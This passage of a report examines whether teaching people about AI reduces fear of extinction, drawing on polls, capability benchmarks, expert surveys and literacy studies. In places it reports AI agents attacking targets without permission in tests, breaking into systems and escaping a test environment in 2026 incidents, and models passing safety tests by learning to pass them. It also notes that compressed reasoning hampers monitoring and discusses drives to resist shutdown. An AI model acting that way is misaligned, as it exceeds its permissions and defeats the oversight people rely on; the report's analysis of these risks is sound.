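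Other polls do little to isolate the effect of the incidents. Reuters reported that in September 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. The margin of error was three points, so the rise could be due to chance. The August figure also came after the first disclosures, so it would already include any immediate reaction to them.

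YouGov found that conservatives, unlike liberals, had not become more worried after the incidents. The incidents were public knowledge, so if they had changed people's minds directly, both groups should have become more worried. Perhaps the two groups get their news from outlets that covered the incidents differently, or trust different people to interpret them.

Timing can rule out a cause that came too late, but it cannot prove that an earlier event caused the fear. In the first half of 2023 people were hearing warnings of extinction, but they were also trying ChatGPT for the first time, reading that it might take their jobs and seeing AI in the news almost every day. Public fear can also increase news coverage, since editors print more stories about fears their readers already have.

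The polls of September 2026 are even harder to interpret, because Politico, CBS News, Reuters and Quinnipiac all published theirs within a few weeks of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, and less than three months after the first disclosures. To separate these influences, researchers would have to question the same people before and after each event and find out what news they had seen. Even then, people who choose to read about rogue AI may already have been worried.

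### Whether the warnings are advertising

A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extremely powerful. Serazio (2026), a media scholar at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that this helps to sell it. Serazio notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were hoping to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, which make sense only if the technology is enormously powerful. Customers may also reason that an AI capable of wiping out civilisation can handle their emails. Serazio does not accuse the people giving the warnings of lying, and says the warnings can work as advertising, "intentional or not", even if the danger is real.

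In 2023, Andrew Ng accused large companies of encouraging fear of extinction to get regulations that would hold back competitors, especially those that give their models away.

The companies' behaviour gives both critics some support. Their leaders signed the 2023 statement, which committed them to nothing, but not the 2025 statement, which would have stopped them from building superintelligence. Amodei has called for a slowdown, which would be a real sacrifice, but only if the other companies agree to slow down too.

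But advertising doesn't explain the warnings in general very well. Turing, Wiener and Hawking had no AI company to promote. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, but they want governments to stop AI companies from building superintelligence. In February 2015, ten months before he helped to found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. So he didn't invent the warning to sell ChatGPT, though he may have found it useful later.

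Several people have also given up good jobs to speak out, including Hinton, Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He believed at the time that refusing would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later let him keep them. Coxon wrote that his own warning was "not a marketing stunt". His denial proves little by itself, but someone trying to promote an employer's product would be unlikely to resign.

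Serazio has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including efficiency and helping people to start businesses. If fear of extinction sold AI to ordinary customers, some of the commercials would probably use it. Fear may work better on investors, who care about how powerful the technology could become. But it could also put them off, since frightened voters may demand laws that reduce the companies' profits.

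People who are suspicious of the warnings should also be suspicious of reassurance, because a company with shares to sell may gain from making its AI sound safe as well as powerful.

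## What AI can and cannot do, and whether that answers the question

The third premise of the education argument is that an accurate account of AI's abilities would show the fear to be misplaced or exaggerated. Such an account does support the claim that the systems in use at the end of 2026 are unlikely to end civilisation. But it doesn't show that their successors will be safe, and some of the limits a lecturer might mention could disappear within a year.

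### What AI does well

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. It scored 72.6% on operating an ordinary computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

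The best-known measure of how well AI does practical work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take and gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR published its latest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

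This number measures how long the tasks take human professionals. People often misread it to mean that an AI agent works unsupervised for a week, but agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, not the agent's chance at each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals had no previous knowledge of the project, so a week of their work is closer to a new employee's week than to an experienced employee's.

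### What AI does badly

The same models are weak at work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Five months earlier, METR (2026) had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 very hard software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, but on an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success and the wrong information.

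AI models show the same weakness in ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave six models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two were at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

Part of the reason is how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for proofs and code, because a computer can check the result. It is much harder when people don't agree on what success is, or when success takes years to show, as in choosing a research direction.

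### How long a "cannot" lasts

In 2021 the AI100 panel listed the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, among the open challenges for AI. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical AI expert had predicted that AI would win a gold medal in 2030, and the typical "superforecaster", someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had predicted 2035.

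Some limits have disappeared faster. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a program can work out the rules of an unfamiliar task without instructions. Huxiu's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026) reports that AI scores rose from 0.51% to 99.9% in about half a year, while people average 48%. If a lecturer had used the test in spring 2026 to show that AI can't cope with anything new, the example would have been out of date by September.

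Even people who follow AI for a living can underestimate its progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) admits that by March this prediction already looked much too cautious. The working week that Faisal reports is about 40 hours, which puts progress near the top of Cotra's range.

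Predictions can also overestimate AI. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Some of the things AI cannot do now may remain beyond it for a long time, but it is hard to know which ones.

METR's figures allow a rough estimate for software work. Suppose that AI can now handle tasks of length H, and that this length doubles every d months. After t months, it will have reached H × 2^(t/d). Someone who says that AI cannot do tasks of length L will be right until that quantity equals L, which happens when

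t = d × log₂(L/H)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from H to L. If H is 40 hours and L is 160 hours, about a month's work, AI needs two doublings to reach a project of that length. At 3.6 months each, the claim stays true for 7.2 months, so a lecturer who made it in November 2026 would be wrong by the following summer.

The table repeats the calculation for longer projects. The last column uses a slower doubling time of about 6.5 months, which METR (2026) estimated in January from a longer run of models.

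| AI "cannot" do a project that takes a person | Doublings needed | Claim lasts, at 3.6 months per doubling | Claim lasts, at 6.5 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (160 hours) | 2.0 | 7 months | 13 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 37 months |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | 32 months | 58 months |

All of this assumes that the trend continues, but progress could slow if companies run short of chips, electricity or money. It could also speed up as AI does more of the research. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

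Errors in H matter less than errors in d. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, because METR's estimates of how long people take are uncertain. An error of that size changes the dates in the third column by only about four months. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the reanalysis could not test one possible bias, that METR may have hired better professionals for the harder tasks.

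The formula also treats every doubling as equally hard, which is not quite right. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to what METR assumes, but the tasks in the table are far longer than most tasks anyone has tested.

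A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy, because they come with clear instructions and a computer can usually score them. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark's design can't support the conclusions people draw from it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

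A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so messy work would be about 18 months behind tidy work if both improved equally fast. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, which would make the delay longer and keep it growing. A lecturer can therefore reasonably use the formula to estimate when AI will manage a long, well-specified software project, but not when it will be good at running a laboratory or a government department.

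### What follows from today's limits

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

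The review is limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and because Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more of the company's private data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

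Other evidence supports the reassurance about current systems, and a lecturer who explains it gives the audience a better reason for calm than a video of a robot falling over would. To take control from humanity, an AI would have to plan well, keep its plans secret and anticipate what its opponents would do. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that agents inside AI companies were completing software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting adversaries.

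If the models are harmless mainly because they are bad at planning, that protection will disappear as their planning improves, and AI companies are trying hard to improve it. The audience can reasonably ask what will keep the next models safe.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Companies test for misbehaviour, but a model may pass because training has taught it to pass that kind of test. For example, OpenAI measured how often a model given a difficult or impossible task attacked targets it did not have permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did in the test. This may be real progress, but Huxiu also reports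 that Astra's written reasoning is much more compressed than before, which makes it harder to supervise the model by reading that reasoning.

Misuse by people is a separate problem, and AI's weaknesses offer less protection against it. A human attacker can supply the goal and the judgement, and needs the AI only for technical skill. Hacking also suits AI's strengths, because a machine can check whether an attack on a computer has worked. According to Huxiu, Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity, and in internal tests it found two previously unknown software flaws. Most attacks by people using AI would fall far short of ending civilisation. The usual example of a possible exception is an engineered pandemic, where the danger also depends on laboratories, materials and how well health services respond.

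People could also lose control gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies look after people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI took over one role after another, institutions would need people less and might serve them less, even if no AI had planned it. Samuel Butler imagined something similar in 1863. AI with poor judgement could still take over these roles, since a company may hand it decisions to save money and time. But a slow process gives voters and courts time to notice and object.

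None of this shows that future AI will be dangerous, since a system that could finish a year-long software project might still do exactly what its users asked. But a list of today's failures can't show that future AI will be safe, so the third premise is true only if "the fear" means fear of the systems people use now.

### What experts estimate

The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024). Its 2,778 respondents, surveyed in the autumn of 2023, had all published at leading AI conferences. One question asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%. The mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very large numbers.

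These figures aren't careful calculations. Grace and colleagues asked other participants about a narrower event, the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader event, although the narrower event can't be more likely. The public made a similar mistake in YouGov's poll about human extinction. About 15% of the researchers who received the survey answered it, and those with strong views may have been more willing to take part.

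The survey is also three years old, and the researchers who took it did so before AI had won an olympiad medal or escaped a test environment. They gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years sooner than researchers had estimated a year earlier.

Skilled forecasters gave much lower figures. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert said 3%. The superforecasters predicted the olympiad result less accurately than the experts did, which is a reason to trust their low figure less. But someone can underestimate how quickly AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

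For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in AI, mostly academics. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows four of them.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
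|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers formed two clusters. Some people saw AI as a tool its users will control, and tended to believe that it will have no goals of its own, that people can switch it off and that the risks are overstated. Others expected advanced AI to act more like an agent and to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The disagreement is therefore mostly about future systems, and two researchers could agree about everything today's models can do and still fall into different clusters.

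Field also found that the least concerned participants knew the least about AI safety research. Of all participants, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the technical term for the paperclip-maker's tendency to gather resources and resist being switched off. The first finding could mean that learning the argument makes experts worry, or equally that worried people read more about it and others have heard enough to decide it isn't worth their time. The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with the practical side of machine learning.

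The sample was small and far from random. Only 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and fewer than a dozen respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the same Cambridge fellowship as Field. The results are therefore more useful for showing how beliefs relate to each other than for estimating how common they are.

The two camps seem to overlap. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 42% thought general AI was too far away to worry about, at least 19% must have agreed with both. Perhaps they were thinking of catastrophes that less advanced AI could cause, such as a large cyber attack.

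### The best case against the fear

Sceptics no longer need to claim that AI is weak. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They still doubt that superintelligence will remake society, and their reasons don't depend on AI being unable to do any particular thing.

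They think the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on the technology. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and decide who is responsible for errors. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this would produce superintelligence, and research requires a lot of open-ended judgement. They want governments to reform institutions and make society better at withstanding shocks, which would help protect against both AI systems themselves and people who misuse them.

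METR's results on judgement and Naam's figures both support the idea of a chasm. The chasm is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence is only months away, but a weaker reason to expect safety, because AI excels at hacking and some other dangerous skills. Slow adoption by hospitals also doesn't slow down criminals or AI companies, and AI companies adopt their own products faster than anyone. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that defenders will have the same tools, and that a criminal with a better program still has to get past banks, police and locked doors.

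Yann LeCun goes further and, according to Field, puts the chance of catastrophe at effectively zero. He has long argued that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, because they learn mostly from text and have little understanding of the physical world. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that text alone would never teach a model, not even a "GPT-5000", that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly by early 2023. LeCun's prediction was wrong, but one failed example doesn't refute his general argument.

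If LeCun is right about language models, dangerous AI will need a new invention, and nobody knows when that will come. This makes the danger less urgent but doesn't remove it, particularly as LeCun is trying to build machines that understand the world. His case for safety therefore needs a further argument about how such machines would behave.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans want to dominate each other because we evolved as social animals for whom status meant survival. Intelligence is separate from that desire, they said, and an AI wouldn't have it unless someone built it in. This is a strong reply to the killer-robot story but a weaker one to instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a desire for power. LeCun answers that engineers will also build in limits, so that the machine can pursue its goal only in permitted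 ways. The people who worry doubt that anyone knows how to do this reliably, and METR's October review gives some support to that doubt, at least for today's models.

LeCun also compares AI to aviation. He wrote in 2024 that it would have been absurd in 1925 to demand rules for jets that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at close to the speed of sound. Engineers made jets safe as they developed them, and he expects the same of AI.

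Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers corrected the faults. This method works only if someone survives to learn from the accident, so whether it can work for AI depends largely on whether small failures come before large ones. The incidents of summer 2026 support LeCun's view to some extent, because nobody died and the companies improved their monitoring in response. But the companies discovered several of the break-ins only afterwards, and a more capable agent might have left less evidence.

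## Whether people who know more about AI fear it less

The fourth premise of the education argument is that teaching people accurately about AI would change their minds. Most teaching about AI covers general topics such as how a language model works, where it fails and how to use it well. People who know more about these topics tend to fear AI slightly less, and one short workshop seems to have reduced pupils' worry about jobs. But researchers have rarely studied whether such knowledge affects the fear of extinction.

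### The deficit model and its record

The deficit model, which assumes that information reduces worry, is older than the debate about AI. In 1985 a Royal Society committee chaired by the geneticist Walter Bodmer urged scientists to explain their work to the public, partly in the hope that people who understood science would make better decisions about it. Surveys showed that many adults could not answer simple questions about science, which seemed a natural explanation for opposition to new technologies. Critics such as the sociologist Brian Wynne objected that people also judge a technology by factors that science education does not change, including who controls it, who profits from it and whether officials have misled them before.

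The critics were right that knowledge explains only a little of people's attitudes to science. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts had slightly more favourable attitudes to science in general. The relationship varied little between countries but a good deal between technologies, so we can infer little about AI from the average.

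*Modifying attitudes about modified foods* (McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues, 2019) found that people who knew more about genetic modification thought better of genetically modified food. When the researchers then taught undergraduates the science over five weeks, the students became more willing to eat the food and less inclined to think it dangerous.

Fernbach, Light and colleagues found in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (2019) that the strongest opponents scored lowest on a test of scientific knowledge but rated their own understanding highest. A survey that relied on self-ratings would have suggested that knowledge makes people hostile to these foods.

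Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, tested 1,540 American adults on science and arithmetic. The best scorers disagreed with each other the most about the danger of climate change, whereas they should have agreed if ignorance were the problem. High scorers were more worried than low scorers among people who valued equality and community, but less worried among people who valued hierarchy and individual freedom. Kahan and colleagues think people use what they know to defend the view their social group already holds.

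AI could follow either pattern. Liberals and conservatives in the United States have moved apart since 2023 on whether AI might end humanity, which looks like the start of what happened with climate change. But *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found almost no difference between the parties on risk in general. About 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans put the risk to society in the top two of five categories. If views of AI become a sign of party loyalty, a good lecture could divide an audience further even as it informs them.

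### What people think they know

According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% of Americans call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. The share who think AI does more harm than good also rose, from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and from 36% to 47% among adults under 30.

The two trends rose together, but this doesn't show that learning about AI put people off it. Gallup reports totals for the whole population, so the people who feel better informed may not be the ones who became more negative. The periods also differ. The share who saw more harm than good was 40% in 2023, then fell for two years before rising again. Something else could also have caused both changes. For example, a year in which employers introduced AI and newspapers wrote about it constantly could make people feel informed and also worry them.

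The figures are only weak evidence against the deficit model. Six more people in every hundred now call themselves knowledgeable. Even if all six had stopped thinking AI harmful, the share of people who think so would have fallen by six points at most, and bad news could easily have outweighed that.

Worry can also rise sharply while self-rated knowledge hardly changes. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* includes international surveys by the polling firm Ipsos. The share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, while the share who said they had a good understanding of AI rose only from 64% to 67%. The list of countries changed a little between the surveys, but probably not enough to explain a 13-point rise in nervousness.

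Some surveys record how often people use AI, which is a rough substitute for what they know about it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Topline Report* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults that summer, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its impact on the country to be negative, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. People who dislike AI may avoid it, so this doesn't show that using it made people less worried. Heavy users were also about as pessimistic as the others about jobs and privacy. Between 57% and 59% of each group expected AI to be bad for jobs, and 68% or 69% expected it to be bad for privacy.

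General education shows a similar pattern. More educated people seem to see more good in AI but no less danger. Eom and colleagues found that 48% of people with a four-year degree thought AI's risk to society was high, the same share as among people who had never been to college. The graduates were more likely to expect large benefits (28% compared with 21%) and to support industry funding for AI research (61% compared with 39%).

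### What people know when researchers test them

The most thorough work that tests what people know about AI is by Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. They criticise most earlier studies for measuring how much people believed they knew. They wrote a multiple-choice test of 25 questions about where companies use AI, how it works, how to use it well and what the law requires. For some studies they used a second test of 17 questions, which they had two chatbots write from a published list of skills.

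In an online poll of 301 people, 64% expected those who understand AI to be the keenest to use it. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company would have aimed new AI products at customers who knew more about AI. But in most of the results, people who knew less about AI were keener to use it. The last column of the table shows how much the average answer changed for each extra question a person got right.

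| Sample | What people rated | Scale | Change per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use AI for written assignments | 1–5 | −0.05 |
| 401 online workers | Use of AI in the past six months | 1–5 | −0.09 |
| 1,006 adults chosen to match the US population | Preference for AI over a person in five tasks | 1–7 | −0.10 |
| 1,000 online participants | Readiness to adopt AI | 1–7 | −0.04 |
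| The same 1,000 | Fear of AI's impact on humanity | 1–7 | −0.09 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person in 26 tasks | 1–7 | −0.05 |

Tully and colleagues argue that less knowledgeable people are more enthusiastic about AI because it seems magical to them. Someone who doesn't know how a program predicts whether a joke is funny may imagine that it has a sense of humour and be awed, while someone who knows that it matches patterns in data is less impressed. In the national sample, people with lower scores were more likely to agree that AI seems like wizardry, and this accounted for part of their enthusiasm.

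A final study of 1,006 people supports the explanation. Half considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated newspaper editorial, and the less knowledgeable people were again keener on AI. The other half considered tasks that don't, such as checking facts for a newspaper, and there the more knowledgeable people were keener.

The team also compared 27 countries and found that people in countries with more AI expertise were less enthusiastic about AI. This is the weakest part of the work, because it measured expertise with things like the number of people with AI jobs, and a country can have many engineers while its public knows little about AI.

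The fear row of the table shows that people who knew more about AI were less afraid, as the deficit model predicts, but the effect was small. People who got five more questions right scored, on average, 0.45 points lower on the seven-point fear scale. The published statistics imply that knowledge accounted for only about 1% of the differences in fear between people.

The same people could therefore be both more afraid of AI and more eager to use it. A person who uses a chatbot gets all the benefit of the answer but adds almost nothing to any danger that AI poses to humanity, so even someone who thinks the danger is serious has little reason to stop. Many people likewise worry about climate change but drive to work every day. The measure of readiness was also broader than its name suggests. One of its four statements was that AI will profoundly change the respondent's daily life, and someone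 who dreads that change could agree with it.

The headline result is therefore not evidence that ignorance makes people comfortable with AI. *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, the team's summary for the publisher's website, makes this mistake easy because it leaves out the result about fear.

A smaller survey suggests that people trained in AI can be both more concerned about it and more enthusiastic. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, questioned 139 students, mostly from one American university. Those in AI-related subjects were more concerned about risks the survey named, such as bias and misuse, but also more willing to adopt AI. They were worse than other students at spotting the same risks in descriptions of real products when the descriptions didn't name them. They may have learned what the risks are without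 learning to recognise them in practice.

### Why experts are more optimistic

If knowing more about AI reassures people, experts should be the most reassured. The AI Index reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts from the second half of 2024. The table shows the share of each group who expected AI to have a positive impact over the next 20 years.

| Area | Experts | Public |
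|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 7% |
| The news people get | 18% | 10% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

The 50-point gap on jobs doesn't measure the effect of knowledge, because experts differ from the public in other ways too. Pew counted people as experts if they lived in the United States, had written for or spoken at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024, and said that their work related to AI. Enthusiasts are more likely to make a career of AI, and people who come to fear it may leave, as Jacob Coxon did. Experts also tend to be well paid for working on AI, which may lead them to expect it to be good for jobs in general. A hairdresser who took a course in machine learning would still depend on customers who could lose their jobs, and might worry about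 that as much as before.

General enthusiasm can't be the whole explanation, though, because the experts were nearly as gloomy as the public about elections and the news. Perhaps they know a lot about what AI can do for a radiologist but no more than anyone else about how voters will react to fabricated videos.

The experts also expect AI to improve faster than the public does. The AI Index reports on a Forecasting Research Institute panel that asked both groups for predictions. Their forecasts of what AI will be able to do matched only 9% of the time, and when they differed, the public expected slower progress in 71% of cases. Tully and colleagues likewise found that people with higher test scores thought AI was more capable. This makes it harder to calm an audience by explaining AI's limits, because an audience that came to think as experts do would expect more powerful machines.

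Expertise does not remove the fear of extinction either. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%.

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 Americans with those of the 100 people *Time* magazine had named the most influential in AI. The public feared that AI would get out of control, while the influential people talked more about regulation. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, since people often want regulation because they fear losing control. The two groups also answered different questions. The public filled in an online form, while the researchers took the influential people's views from magazine interviews.

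### What courses change

Researchers have to teach people about AI to find out whether teaching reduces fear. Surveys of students who have already taken courses offer only hints. *Latent profile analysis of artificial intelligence anxiety among undergraduate nursing students* found that those who had taken AI courses were less likely to be in the most anxious group, but calmer students may have been more willing to sign up. *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes*, a survey of 335 trainee teachers, found that literacy and earlier training together accounted for about 4% of the differences in anxiety, and that trainees with earlier training had attitudes to AI as negative as those without it. *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* also found that students who knew more were less anxious, but states that this is not evidence that teaching would help.

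Three studies measured people's attitudes before and after a course.

| Course | People | Measure | Before | After | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour workshop in Palermo | 20 or 21 pupils | Threat to jobs, safety and wellbeing (1–7) | 4.17 | 3.73 | Yes |
| | | Threat to human identity (1–7) | 4.08 | 3.57 | Yes |
| Free online course from Cyprus | 169 adults | Negative attitudes (1–5) | 2.73 | 2.76 | No |
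| | | Positive attitudes (1–5) | 3.79 | 3.87 | Yes |
| 14-week university course in Türkiye | 34 trainee teachers | Anxiety about AI | 3.69 | 3.74 | No |

The best support for the argument that education can reduce fear of AI comes from a workshop described in *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (Theophilou, Koyutürk and colleagues, 2023). It was designed to show pupils aged 16 to 18 what ChatGPT could not do. After a short talk about AI, the pupils spent about 20 minutes trying to make ChatGPT teach them about democracy in a lively way, with brief explanations and questions instead of long lists. ChatGPT followed such complicated instructions badly. The instructor then explained its limits, taught the pupils to write better instructions and let them try again.

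Both measures of threat fell modestly, by about a third of a standard deviation. Most of the change on the first measure came from one question, on whether AI is costing people work, where agreement dropped from 4.6 to 3.3. The statement on that measure closest to extinction was that AI is, in the long term, "a direct threat to man's wellbeing and safety". Agreement with it also fell, but by too little to rule out chance.

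The pupils knew the purpose of the research and filled in the second questionnaire at the end of the workshop, so some may have given the answers they thought their instructor wanted. The lesson would also be hard to repeat, because it relied on pupils watching ChatGPT fail to follow instructions in 2023. A current model would follow them easily, and a class that saw it succeed might leave more worried about jobs than before.

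The course from Cyprus, described in *Educating the Public in Artificial Intelligence* (Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues, 2026), was longer and broader. Its eight units ran between April and June 2025 and covered subjects including machine learning, language models, search engines and the ethics of AI. People who finished rated their own knowledge of AI much higher after the course, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Their positive attitudes towards AI rose slightly, but their negative attitudes did not fall. Agreement changed significantly for only one negative statement, that organisations use AI unethically, and it increased.

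The questionnaire, which the psychologists Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway published in 2020, has eight negative statements, including one that AI might take control of people. So the course comes close to testing whether education reduces the fear this report is about, and it made no significant difference. But the participants were unusual. Nearly three-quarters had a master's degree, they liked AI from the start, and about half of those who had registered dropped out. Because the participants weren't very afraid to begin with, the course could not have reduced their fear by much.

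*The impact of AI integration in project preparation in education course* (Sat, 2025) reports on a course that taught trainee teachers to use AI tools at every stage of a research project. Sat found no change in their anxiety, overall or on any part of the scale. With 34 students, the study would probably have detected a change of half a standard deviation but could easily have missed one the size of Palermo's.

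None of the three had a comparison group that took no course, so news or repeating the questions could have caused the changes or hidden them. Interviews have the same weakness, but they also give people's reasons. In *SPIRAL integration of generative AI in an undergraduate creative media course* (2025), students whose fears had mostly been about their careers said they were less afraid by the end. In line with the deficit model, one told the interviewer that "understanding it has made me fear it less".

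### Whether any of this reaches the fear of extinction

No study described here asked people before and after a general course how likely they thought human extinction was. The fear scale that Tully and colleagues used comes closest among the surveys, because one of its four statements was that AI "will turn against humans". But they reported only the total for all four statements, and the other three were about people becoming obsolete, losing their humanity and losing touch with each other.

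The questionnaires researchers usually use are part of the reason. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism* describes a common anxiety scale with 21 questions. Eight are about learning to use AI, six about losing jobs, four about wider social and technical risks and three about humanlike machines. A student's score could fall a lot just from getting used to the software. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that people familiar with AI tended to trust it more, but that almost none of the research covered artificial general intelligence. Whether someone trusts a hospital's diagnostic program is a poor guide to what they expect from a superintelligence.

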